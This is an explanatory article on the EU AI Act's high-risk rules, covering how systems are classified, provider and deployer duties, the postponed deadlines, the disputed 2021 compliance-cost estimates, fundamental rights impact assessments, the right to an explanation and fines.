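# The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, AI adoption in Europe and the calls for reform

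## What the AI Act counts as high-risk, and whom it binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. It covers companies and public bodies in nearly every sector. It also applies to suppliers outside Europe when they put an AI system on the EU market or when someone uses the system's output in the EU. It does not cover military or national security uses, or systems that serve only scientific research.

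The AI Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a safety function in a product. Critics expect these duties to slow the use of AI in Europe, while defenders expect them to build the trust that wider use needs. They disagree about whether the Act will achieve one of its own aims, since Article 1 says it is meant to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI as well as protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

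The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Any claim by either side about how the duties affect adoption is therefore a forecast, an interpretation of how firms are reacting in advance, or an inference from another law.

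### Four levels of risk

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Machine learning easily fits the definition, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that older expert systems, which reason from rules and facts encoded by human specialists, can fit it too.

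The Act sorts these systems into four levels. The top level consists of practices that it bans outright. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and (since 2 December 2026) apps that "nudify" people without their consent. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful only if they meet a set of requirements. Systems at the third level carry only a duty of openness. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are not talking to a person, and deepfakes must carry a label. Everything else counts as minimal risk and carries no duties specific to its risk level. The Commission cites an estimate that 85% of AI systems would fall into this last group, but the estimate dates from when it was preparing its proposal, before chatbots arrived in ordinary offices.

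The risk level depends far more on the use than on the technique. The same language model can be used in a spam filter (minimal risk), a customer-service chatbot (transparency requirements only) and a program that ranks job candidates (high risk). A separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose AI, covers the large models themselves.

### High-risk by use: Annex III

A system can become high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III to the Act names eight areas, with specific uses in each. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reprints the annex as it stood on 27 July 2026, has the full list. In short:

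- biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, reading their emotions
- critical infrastructure: safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
- education and training: admissions, marking, placing students at a level, watching for cheating in tests
- employment: recruitment, promotion, dismissal, some allocation of tasks, monitoring of staff
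- essential services: eligibility for public benefits, credit scores, pricing of life and health insurance, sorting of emergency calls
- law enforcement: for instance, judging the reliability of evidence
- migration, asylum and border control: for instance, helping officials examine visa applications
- justice and democratic processes: helping judges research and apply the law, or influencing how people vote

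Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. If a supermarket chain buys software to read CVs and rank applicants for shop jobs, that software is an Annex III system, even though it could never physically hurt anyone. In other areas, the list excludes uses closely related to the ones it covers. It includes credit scoring but not the detection of financial fraud, and it leaves out face checks that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

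Article 6(3) exempts a system within the eight areas if it poses no significant risk of harm and does one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, is always high-risk, so a tool that ranks candidates almost certainly would not qualify. A supplier who relies on the exemption must document the reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

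The checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* puts a system's "intended purpose" before either annex. This is the use the supplier specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Suppliers therefore have some control over how the law classifies their products, and buyers have to check that their planned use matches the stated purpose. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses within the eight areas if they are at least as risky as those already listed, or remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk.

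### High-risk by product: Annex I

Annex I lists existing EU product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is an Annex I system if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment (a check, before sale or use, that it meets the law's requirements). The European Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery, where a fault could injure the patient.

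Only some regulated products that contain AI meet both conditions for being high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026). The European Union also tightened the definition of a safety component in 2026, because it judged that the old wording risked covering too much. The definition now excludes AI that serves only convenience, user assistance, performance or non-safety quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A feature that reduces a device's power consumption would normally be excluded, but not if a fault in it could make the device overheat. Under the same amendment, the detailed requirements for AI in machines will come through the EU's machinery law instead of directly from the Act.

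### Provider and deployer

Most of the obligations fall on the provider. This is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work. In the supermarket example, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. If the chain's own engineers wrote the ranking program for in-house use, the chain would be both.

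A buyer can also become a provider after the sale. Under Article 25, a company that turns a general office chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's obligations. This is probably the easiest way for firms that experiment with bought-in AI to take on a developer's obligations by accident. The European Union spelled out in 2026 that the original supplier must then give the company technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless the supplier had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

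The provider's duties start at the design stage and continue after sale. The provider must operate a risk management process and ensure that training and testing data meet quality criteria, which includes looking for bias. It must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge compliance, build the system to log events automatically, and supply instructions for use. The system must allow human oversight and reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also maintain a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for keeping the product compliant. It must complete the conformity assessment before sale or first use and monitor the system's performance afterwards.

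Small and medium-sized enterprises may submit the technical documentation on a simplified form, as may small mid-caps, which are slightly larger firms with fewer than 750 staff. Deployers have fewer duties, which include human oversight and, for some deployers, a written assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

### Standards, assessors and inspectors

The Act's requirements for providers are broad. It sets no minimum accuracy for a CV-ranking tool, for example. Harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, are meant to supply this detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, counts only one published standard for high-risk AI so far, on quality management.

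Notified bodies are the outside assessors, which national authorities designate for particular types of system. According to the AI Omnibus, biometric systems are the only ones in Annex III that can currently require assessment by a notified body. The company behind the supermarket's software would therefore assess its own product. For Annex I systems, the product's own safety law sets the procedure, and some of those laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards.

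National market surveillance authorities check systems and enforce the rules. They can demand a provider's documentation and take a non-compliant system off the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### The dates as they now stand

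The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the changes of July 2026. The table adds the 2030 deadline, which comes from the AI Omnibus itself.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, rules on staff's AI literacy, the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
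| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
| **2 December 2027** | **Main duties for Annex III systems** |
| **2 August 2028** | **Main duties for Annex I systems** |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The original dates for the two rows in bold were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers moved the dates mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late.

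### The adoption rate, and why firms react early

Testing whether the rules slow AI down requires a measure of AI use. The usual one is the adoption rate, the share of enterprises that report using at least one AI technology. Large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones, so a rate means little without the survey's name and the firm sizes it covers.

The adoption rate is a crude measure for this dispute because it counts firms that use AI regardless of what they use it for. A firm that uses AI only to translate emails counts as much as a bank that scores borrowers with it. If every bank in Europe gave up AI credit scoring but kept its chatbots, the rate would not change.

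Duties that begin in December 2027 can affect purchases in 2026. Business software stays in use for years, so a firm choosing a recruitment tool now has to guess whether the supplier will comply, how much compliance will add to the price, and sometimes whether the tool is high-risk at all. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help with classification but are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lawyers are already telling clients to plan. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm A&O Shearman, has sections on compliance priorities and the deadlines to plan around, which is evidence of early preparation but not of cancelled orders.

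Expecting the rules could also increase adoption. The European Commission argues that AI's risks, if left unregulated, create distrust and legal uncertainty, which slow uptake. By that reasoning, a cautious buyer such as a hospital might commit sooner because it knows that requirements are coming.

Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. The exemption covers deployers too. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged, and buyers have a reason to prefer an established model to a new one, even if they sign the contract later.

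It is uncertain how useful this exemption will be for AI, because suppliers update software frequently. The wording is also unclear about small updates. Under the article, only "significant changes" end the exemption, but the accompanying recital grants it for as long as the design "remains unchanged". The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless of their age.

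## 2021 to 2023: the first estimates of what the rules would cost

The first estimates of what the high-risk duties would cost date from 2021, the year of the Commission's proposal. They range from about €10,000 to €400,000 for a firm with one high-risk system, and from a few hundred million to more than €10 billion a year for the whole EU. All are forecasts about a draft law, and nearly all rest on the same calculations. The two sides disagreed about which parts of those calculations to use.

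The calculations come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission ordered from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study estimated the cost of five requirements that the Commission had set out in a 2020 policy paper, before it wrote the proposal. The Commission then used the study's figures, with changes, in its own *Impact Assessment* (2021). People often confuse the two documents. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, warned readers to treat them as separate sources because the Commission had left out some categories of cost that the study included.

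### The price of one system

Renda and colleagues listed the tasks that each requirement would create, took the time for each task from the German government's standard table, and multiplied it by a wage of €32 an hour. They then added the cost of purchases and extra staff. They made their estimates for an "AI unit", meaning €170,000 worth of AI development. A system that costs €340,000 to develop counts as two units, so the estimated compliance cost rises in proportion to the development cost.

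| Requirement | Cost per AI unit in the study | What the Commission did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted it |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted it |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted it |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Treated it as the user's cost |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left it out for firms that follow normal good practice |
| **Total** | **€29,277** | **€10,780 before any discount** |

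The much-quoted 17% overhead comes from dividing the total of €29,277 by €170,000, which gives 17.2%. About €11,000 of the total pays for 343 hours of work, €12,800 pays for a fifth of a full-time employee, and most of the remaining €5,500 pays for outside security testing.

The 17% figure applies to a firm that does none of this already. Few firms are in that position, so Renda and colleagues also calculated a discount for "business as usual". They assumed that sectors which handle a lot of data already do more of the required work, that normal practice could cover at most half the cost, and that the other sectors would catch up over time. By 2025 the discount averages 36%, which lowers the cost to €18,629, or 11% of the price of the system. The method is rough because it relies on these assumptions, and nobody measured how much of the work firms were already doing.

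Other inputs are also uncertain. The €170,000 comes largely from price guides on the websites of software and marketing firms. Because the model scales all compliance costs to the price, its estimate for a €17,000 tool would be only about €2,900, although documenting a cheap tool might take almost as long as documenting an expensive one. Experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would add about €11,000 per unit and raise the 17% to 24%. Renda and colleagues also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, who they found charge between €250 and €1,600 an hour.

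The Commission estimated a much lower cost for the provider. It assigned human oversight to the user, the draft's word for what the Act now calls a deployer. It put the cost of that oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year, or about a tenth of one employee's time. It left out the cost of robustness and accuracy, reasoning that any firm has to make sure its product works. It then assumed that normal practice would cover about a third of the remaining cost, which left €6,000 to €7,000 per system by 2025. The Commission describes this as roughly 4–5% of the development cost, although its figures work out to 3.5–4.1%.

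Dropping the largest item because good firms pay for it anyway is debatable. Benjamin Mueller, the Commission's main critic, told the technology news site Tech Monitor that if this argument were true, there would be less need for the law. A Commission spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights "cannot be left to the good will of companies". That is a reasonable case for the law, but it also implies that some firms do not do this work today, and for them the €10,733 would be an additional cost.

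### Outside assessment and quality management

Providers must also show that they comply, and Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of two ways to do so. In the first, a notified body examines a single product, which costs the provider €16,800 to €23,000. The upper figure includes €4,800 for the provider's own paperwork and €18,200 for the notified body's fees. The lower figure applies when the product already has to pass another EU safety check and can share some of the testing.

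In the second route, the notified body audits the provider's quality management system and reviews the documentation for each product. The figures for this route come mainly from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who described a medical device company with 100 employees and one product. Six of the eleven workshop participants who responded thought these estimates were the most realistic. A company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 up front, including the assessment of its first product. A company that only has to upgrade its existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800.

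Both would then pay €9,000 a year for an audit and €62,400 a year for a full-time employee to keep the system up to date, a total of €71,400. Renda and colleagues say that for companies with an existing system, employing this person is indistinguishable from normal practice, but they include the salary in the total.

The first route looks far cheaper, but it may not be available in practice. Experts told the study team that notified bodies for medical devices did not offer such examinations for software, because they lacked the expertise and nobody can test software exhaustively.

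The Commission counted much less. For products that need a notified body, it included €3,000 to €7,500 for a review of the documentation and assumed that the companies already had a quality management system. It acknowledged that an auditor would have to check the updated system, at €1,000 to €2,000 a day, but did not say how many days this would take. The study estimated that audit at €32,550 to €65,100, which amounts to 21 to 42 days at its rate of €1,550 a day. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff defended leaving out quality management costs by arguing that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems and that counting them would be "misleading".

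The presumption is plausible for makers of medical devices or lifts, but less so for a start-up that sells CV-ranking software. The draft let such a company assess its own product but still required it to have a quality management system, and the Commission gave no estimate of what building one would cost.

### The €31 billion forecast

In July 2021, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) forecast that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller was a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-industry think tank in the United States. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the annual cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and the cost to a small or medium-sized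 firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000.

CEPS defended its own study in September with a reply, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Its main objection was that Mueller seemed to have applied the 17% to all AI investment in Europe, when the main duties would cover only high-risk systems. The yearly figures in the CEPS study support this suspicion, since they add up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025 if every AI system is covered and nothing is deducted for normal practice.

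The table shows how that sum changes with the two disputed assumptions. It uses the study's faster forecast of market growth and leaves out the costs of conformity assessment and quality management.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Cost 2021–2025, no discount | Cost 2021–2025, with the study's discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
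| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Lowering that share from 100% to 10% cuts the cost by 90%, while the discount for normal practice cuts it by less than a quarter. The growth forecast also matters: under the study's slower one, the cost would be €13.6 billion even if every system counted as high-risk and no discount applied.

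Mueller defended the forecast by pointing to the size of the sectors involved. Education, finance, health, IT and the other sectors that Mueller classed as high-risk make up about 35% of the economy by value. CEPS objected that the draft covered particular uses within these sectors, not whole sectors. In education, for instance, the draft covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not a school's timetabling software. CEPS is right, and even the 35% share gives €11 billion at most, which is too little to support the forecast.

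Mueller's five-year period is also odd, because it appears to start in 2021, although Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022. The main high-risk duties did not apply in any of those years. Even so, the number still appears in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites a document from September 2025.

The Commission estimated a total cost across the EU of €100 million to €500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside assessment. It applied a cost rate of 4–5% to forecast investment of €65 billion, assuming that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. Renda and colleagues estimated a higher total of about €1.5 billion in 2025, even though their assumed share of 10% was within the Commission's range. Half of their total was for conformity assessment, because they assumed that every high-risk system would go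 to an outside assessor. The proposal did not require this for most Annex III systems.

### One firm under both sets of assumptions

The difference is easier to see for a single company. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes one high-risk product, the AI in it cost €170,000 to develop, and a notified body has to assess the product. The left column below follows the Commission, and the right column uses the study's full costs, which Mueller drew on.

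| Provider's cost in the first year | Commission's assumptions | Study's full costs |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements themselves | €6,000–7,000 | €29,277 |
| Assessment, with a quality management system already in place | €3,000–7,500 | €189,150–246,200 |
| Assessment, with a new quality management system | no estimate | €264,400–401,450 |
| **Total, system already in place** | **€9,000–14,500** | **about €218,000–275,000** |
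| **Total, new system** | **no estimate** | **about €294,000–431,000** |

The totals are simple sums. The right-hand totals may count some paperwork twice, and the left-hand totals leave out the audit days that the Commission listed but did not total. Even so, for a firm that already has a quality management system, the right-hand estimate is at least 15 times the Commission's. If the €62,400 cost of an employee is treated as part of normal practice, the right-hand total for that firm falls to between €156,000 and €213,000, which is still more than ten times the Commission's figure.

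Mueller's €400,000 matches the top of the range for assessment with a new system. CEPS objected that its own numbers were "actually different" and that Mueller had probably added a year of maintenance to the set-up cost. This objection is weak because Renda and colleagues added the same two costs and published the result, €264,400 to €401,450, for a company of 100 people with no existing system.

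The Commission's better answer, given to Tech Monitor, was that Mueller had applied the figure to small businesses with up to 50 employees, when the expert had described a company of 100. For a company of 50, the study gives €216,000 to €319,000 without an existing quality management system and about €159,000 to €202,000 with one. The Commission also called the €400,000 case "truly exceptional", since most of the firms concerned would already have such a system. Mueller replied that this would favour established companies over new ones. Renda and colleagues' findings partly support him, since they expected the one-off cost to deter some newcomers from high-risk AI and to affect established firms less.

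Mueller also calculated that €400,000 would take 40% of the annual profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the calculation and described such a firm as the average European SME. But most of the €400,000 is a one-off expense, and from the second year the cost would fall to €71,400, or about 7% of the same profits.

The firm is also not an average SME. The Commission puts the average SME's yearly value added, which has to cover both wages and profits, at €174,000, so such a firm cannot be making €1 million in profit. Still, in the study's model, even the smallest company without a quality management system would face fixed costs of at least €167,000 in its first year, nearly the whole value added of an average SME. The consultancy Intellera (2022) wanted a better-regulated market, but it too was concerned about small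 firms. It re-estimated the study's costs for SMEs and warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple them.

The costs for a company that sells CV-ranking software to a supermarket fall between the two columns, because it would assess its own product. Without the assessors' fees, the study's figures come to €124,900 to €224,900 to set up a quality management system and document the product, plus €62,400 a year to run the system. That may well be too much for recruitment software, because the figures come from medical devices and include €30,000 for an information security system that Renda and colleagues expected to become best practice. But the Commission's €6,000 to €7,000 is almost certainly too little for a company that has to build a quality management system from scratch.

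### How many systems would be high-risk

The high-risk share matters a great deal, but there was little evidence for it in 2021. Renda and colleagues assumed 10% and wrote that the real proportion was unknown. The Commission reasoned that high-risk uses are exceptional and should therefore make up no more than 5–15% of the total. Mueller fairly called the 10% arbitrary, but the 35% is arbitrary too.

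In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, applied the draft rules to 106 AI systems used in business functions such as human resources, accounting and customer service. Its study, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, classed 18% of the systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not determine the class of the other 40%. The high-risk share of this sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, and even the low end is above the Commission's upper estimate.

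On the study's discounted figures, the rules would cost about €4.4 billion over five years if 18% of systems were high-risk, and about €14 billion if 58% were. These are rough estimates, because the 106 systems were not a random sample of European AI and the percentages don't reflect how much each system costs. The draft also lacked the exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks now in Article 6(3), which may take some of the doubtful cases out of the high-risk group.

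The 40% figure is probably the more important finding for adoption, because a company that cannot tell whether its system is high-risk has to pay for legal advice, prepare for duties that may never apply, or go without the system. None of the 2021 estimates included the cost of this uncertainty.

### From costs to adoption

Mueller's forecast that compliance costs would reduce investment by almost 20% requires an assumption about how buyers react to higher prices. If companies kept their AI budgets fixed and every system became 17% more expensive, they could buy about 15% less AI. For the fall to reach almost 20%, some companies would also have to cut their budgets. If budgets stayed fixed and only a tenth of systems became 17% more expensive, the fall would be about 1.5%, most of it in high-risk uses.

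The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, written for Britain's own AI policy, criticises the EU study for estimating only compliance costs. The study did not estimate how much of the cost providers would pass on to customers, or how the rules would affect consumers' trust. Renda and colleagues also did not estimate the cost of delay, although a provider loses sales while it waits for a certificate. Some of the people they interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI systems. That would lower total compliance costs, so a low total could partly reflect companies deciding not to build such systems.

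The Commission expected the rules to have two opposing effects. Higher costs would make AI projects less attractive, while greater trust and legal certainty would raise demand. It wrote that the overall impact would depend on the balance between the two. It expected faster uptake, but it estimated only the costs. Mueller told Tech Monitor that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding back European AI start-ups.

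The Commission accepted that some systems might disappear from the market. It gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business in such a case. It also expected some providers to move their investment to uses outside the high-risk list, where the extra costs would not apply.

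## 2024: what the adopted law asks of an organisation that uses a high-risk system

The 2021 cost estimates were based on a draft of the Act and dealt mostly with providers. Before the Act became law, negotiators exempted some systems from the high-risk group and added obligations for organisations that use the rest. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023. They reached a deal on 9 December 2023 and approved the text between March and May 2024, according to the chronology at European Sources Online.

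The Commission's draft classed every system intended for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Council wanted to leave out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision, and the Parliament wanted to include only systems that posed a significant risk. The exemption in Article 6(3) draws on both ideas.

The draft already required deployers to follow the instructions, feed the system relevant data, monitor how it worked and keep its logs. The final Act also requires them to have competent people oversee the system and to inform the people affected. It gives those people a right to an explanation and requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Parliament's version would have required that assessment from nearly every deployer of an Annex III system, and would have made employers consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement.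 The final text limits the assessment to a much smaller group and only requires employers to inform the representatives.

### The exemption for systems that do not sway decisions

The exemption covers Annex III systems that do one of four limited jobs and pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. Software that sorts job applications by vacancy number performs a narrow procedural task. A program that polishes the wording of an appraisal improves work that a manager has already finished. A school could use a program to check whether a teacher's marks depart from their usual pattern, provided that a person reviews the result before anyone changes a mark. A tool that translates foreign certificates for a recruiter does preparatory work.

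Leaving the final decision to a person is not enough to secure the exemption. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, warns employers that a tool may still be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016, and nearly any program that scores job applicants or borrowers meets it. The rule "matters enormously for HR systems, credit decisioning" and similar predictive tools, according to a commentator in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. The exemption therefore helps makers of supporting tools much more than makers of tools used to assess people.

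The provider decides whether to claim the exemption, but the customer shares the risk that an authority will later reject the provider's reasoning. The customer would then be using a high-risk system without having prepared for it. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to show its written assessment to the authorities on request. It gives customers no such right, so a careful buyer would ask for the assessment in the contract.

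### Article 26, duty by duty

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. Most apply to every deployer, but a few apply only to employers, public bodies or the police.

A deployer must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions. The instructions also limit what the system may be used for. If a ranking tool's instructions cover only office jobs and applications in German, a firm that uses it to hire warehouse workers who apply in Polish is in breach.

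The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that work. The Act does not set how many people are needed or how much time they should spend on it. Deployers may decide how to organise their staff, as long as they carry out the oversight measures specified by the provider. Authority is probably the most important of the three requirements. A junior recruiter who can see that the system's ranking of candidates is wrong but cannot overrule it does not meet the standard.

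To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A bank that feeds three-year-old income figures into a credit model would have trouble showing that its data meets this requirement.

The deployer must monitor the system as the instructions describe and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to believe that even using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

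The definition of a serious incident, which Osborne Clarke reprints, covers accidents and also breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A ranking tool that systematically marks down women could therefore cause a serious incident. The employer would then have to report evidence of its own discrimination to an authority, which could discourage some employers from checking for bias. Checking can also require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. Since July 2026 the Act has let deployers use such data to detect bias in exceptional cases, under strict safeguards, but it does not require them to test for bias.

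Deployers must keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold all the logs, so the two parties have to settle in the contract who keeps which ones.

Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. The Act does not require their consent, but it allows member states to keep or introduce rules that protect workers better. An organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people, such as job applicants, borrowers or students, must also tell them that it is doing so, even when a member of staff takes the decision.

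Public authorities must register their use of a system in the EU database. If they find that the system itself is missing from the database, they may not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. Private companies have no such duty. Police forces that search recorded footage for a suspect's face must request authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation for the first identification of a suspect. The police must also report on their searches every year. All deployers must cooperate with the authorities.

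### Who must assess the effects on fundamental rights

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before they first use the system. The requirement does not apply to safety systems for critical infrastructure.

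The term "public services" is vague. Recital 96 mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. Article 27 applies to organisations that provide such services, and the duty is not limited to the systems they use to provide them. On a literal reading, a private hospital would have to make an assessment for the software it uses to recruit cleaners, while a supermarket using the same software would not.

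The assessment has six parts. The right-hand column shows what a bank might write about a system that scores applicants for consumer loans.

| What the assessment must describe | A bank's possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | First screening of applications for unsecured loans |
| How long and how often | Continuously, for about 50,000 applications a year |
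| The people and groups it is likely to affect | All applicants, especially young people and recent immigrants with short credit histories |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Refusals caused by missing data, or by a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin |
| How human oversight will work | Credit officers review borderline scores and can overrule them |
| What happens if the risks materialise | A complaints desk, a named manager, and a rule for switching the system off |

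The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, using a template that the Commission's AI Office has to develop. The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases and must update the document when the facts change. The authority does not have to approve the assessment, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must give up the system. The duty is therefore closer to a requirement to consider and record the risks than to a licensing requirement. It will mostly take staff time, and should rarely block a purchase unless the deployer itself decides that the risks are too high.

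Much of the content overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for risky uses of personal data. The law firm activeMind.legal explains that the GDPR document can cover part of the new duty, but the deployer must add the aspects specific to fundamental rights. The European Union made this easier in 2026 by letting deployers refer to sections of the GDPR document or copy them.

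Public bodies could face more work than the Act itself requires. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states may require more rigorous scrutiny, whereas the provider's duties are the same across the EU. If so, a city that wants to use AI to assess benefit claims could face much more work in one country than in another, even with the same product from the same supplier.

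### The right to an explanation

A person can demand an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on an Annex III system's output if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* says the deployer must explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The rule again excludes critical infrastructure.

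BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had campaigned for this right, according to its paper *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. That standard is demanding for a company that bought its software. A recruiter can say that the tool ranked an applicant 38th out of 50 and that the company interviewed nobody below tenth place. But to explain the ranking, the recruiter depends on what the provider has built into the product.

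It is debatable how much the Article 86 right adds, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that software makes alone. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited effect. The EU's Court of Justice widened the GDPR right in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 adds most where software advises and a person really decides, which is how many employers would describe their hiring.

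The starting date of the right to an explanation under Article 86 is also unclear. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium that predates the 2026 amendment, gives 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so that date is formally unchanged. But the rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so until December 2027 people arguably have a right to an explanation of decisions by a category of system that does not yet legally exist. A company that receives such a request now can probably refuse it under the AI Act, but not necessarily under the GDPR.

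### What a deployer can be fined

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, the general limit for high-risk duties. The higher figure normally applies, but since the 2026 amendment the lower one has applied to small mid-caps. A firm with 400 employees and a turnover of €80 million is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise, but it can be a small mid-cap if it stays within the financial limits for that group. Its maximum fine is then €2.4 million, down from €15 million before the amendment. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million.

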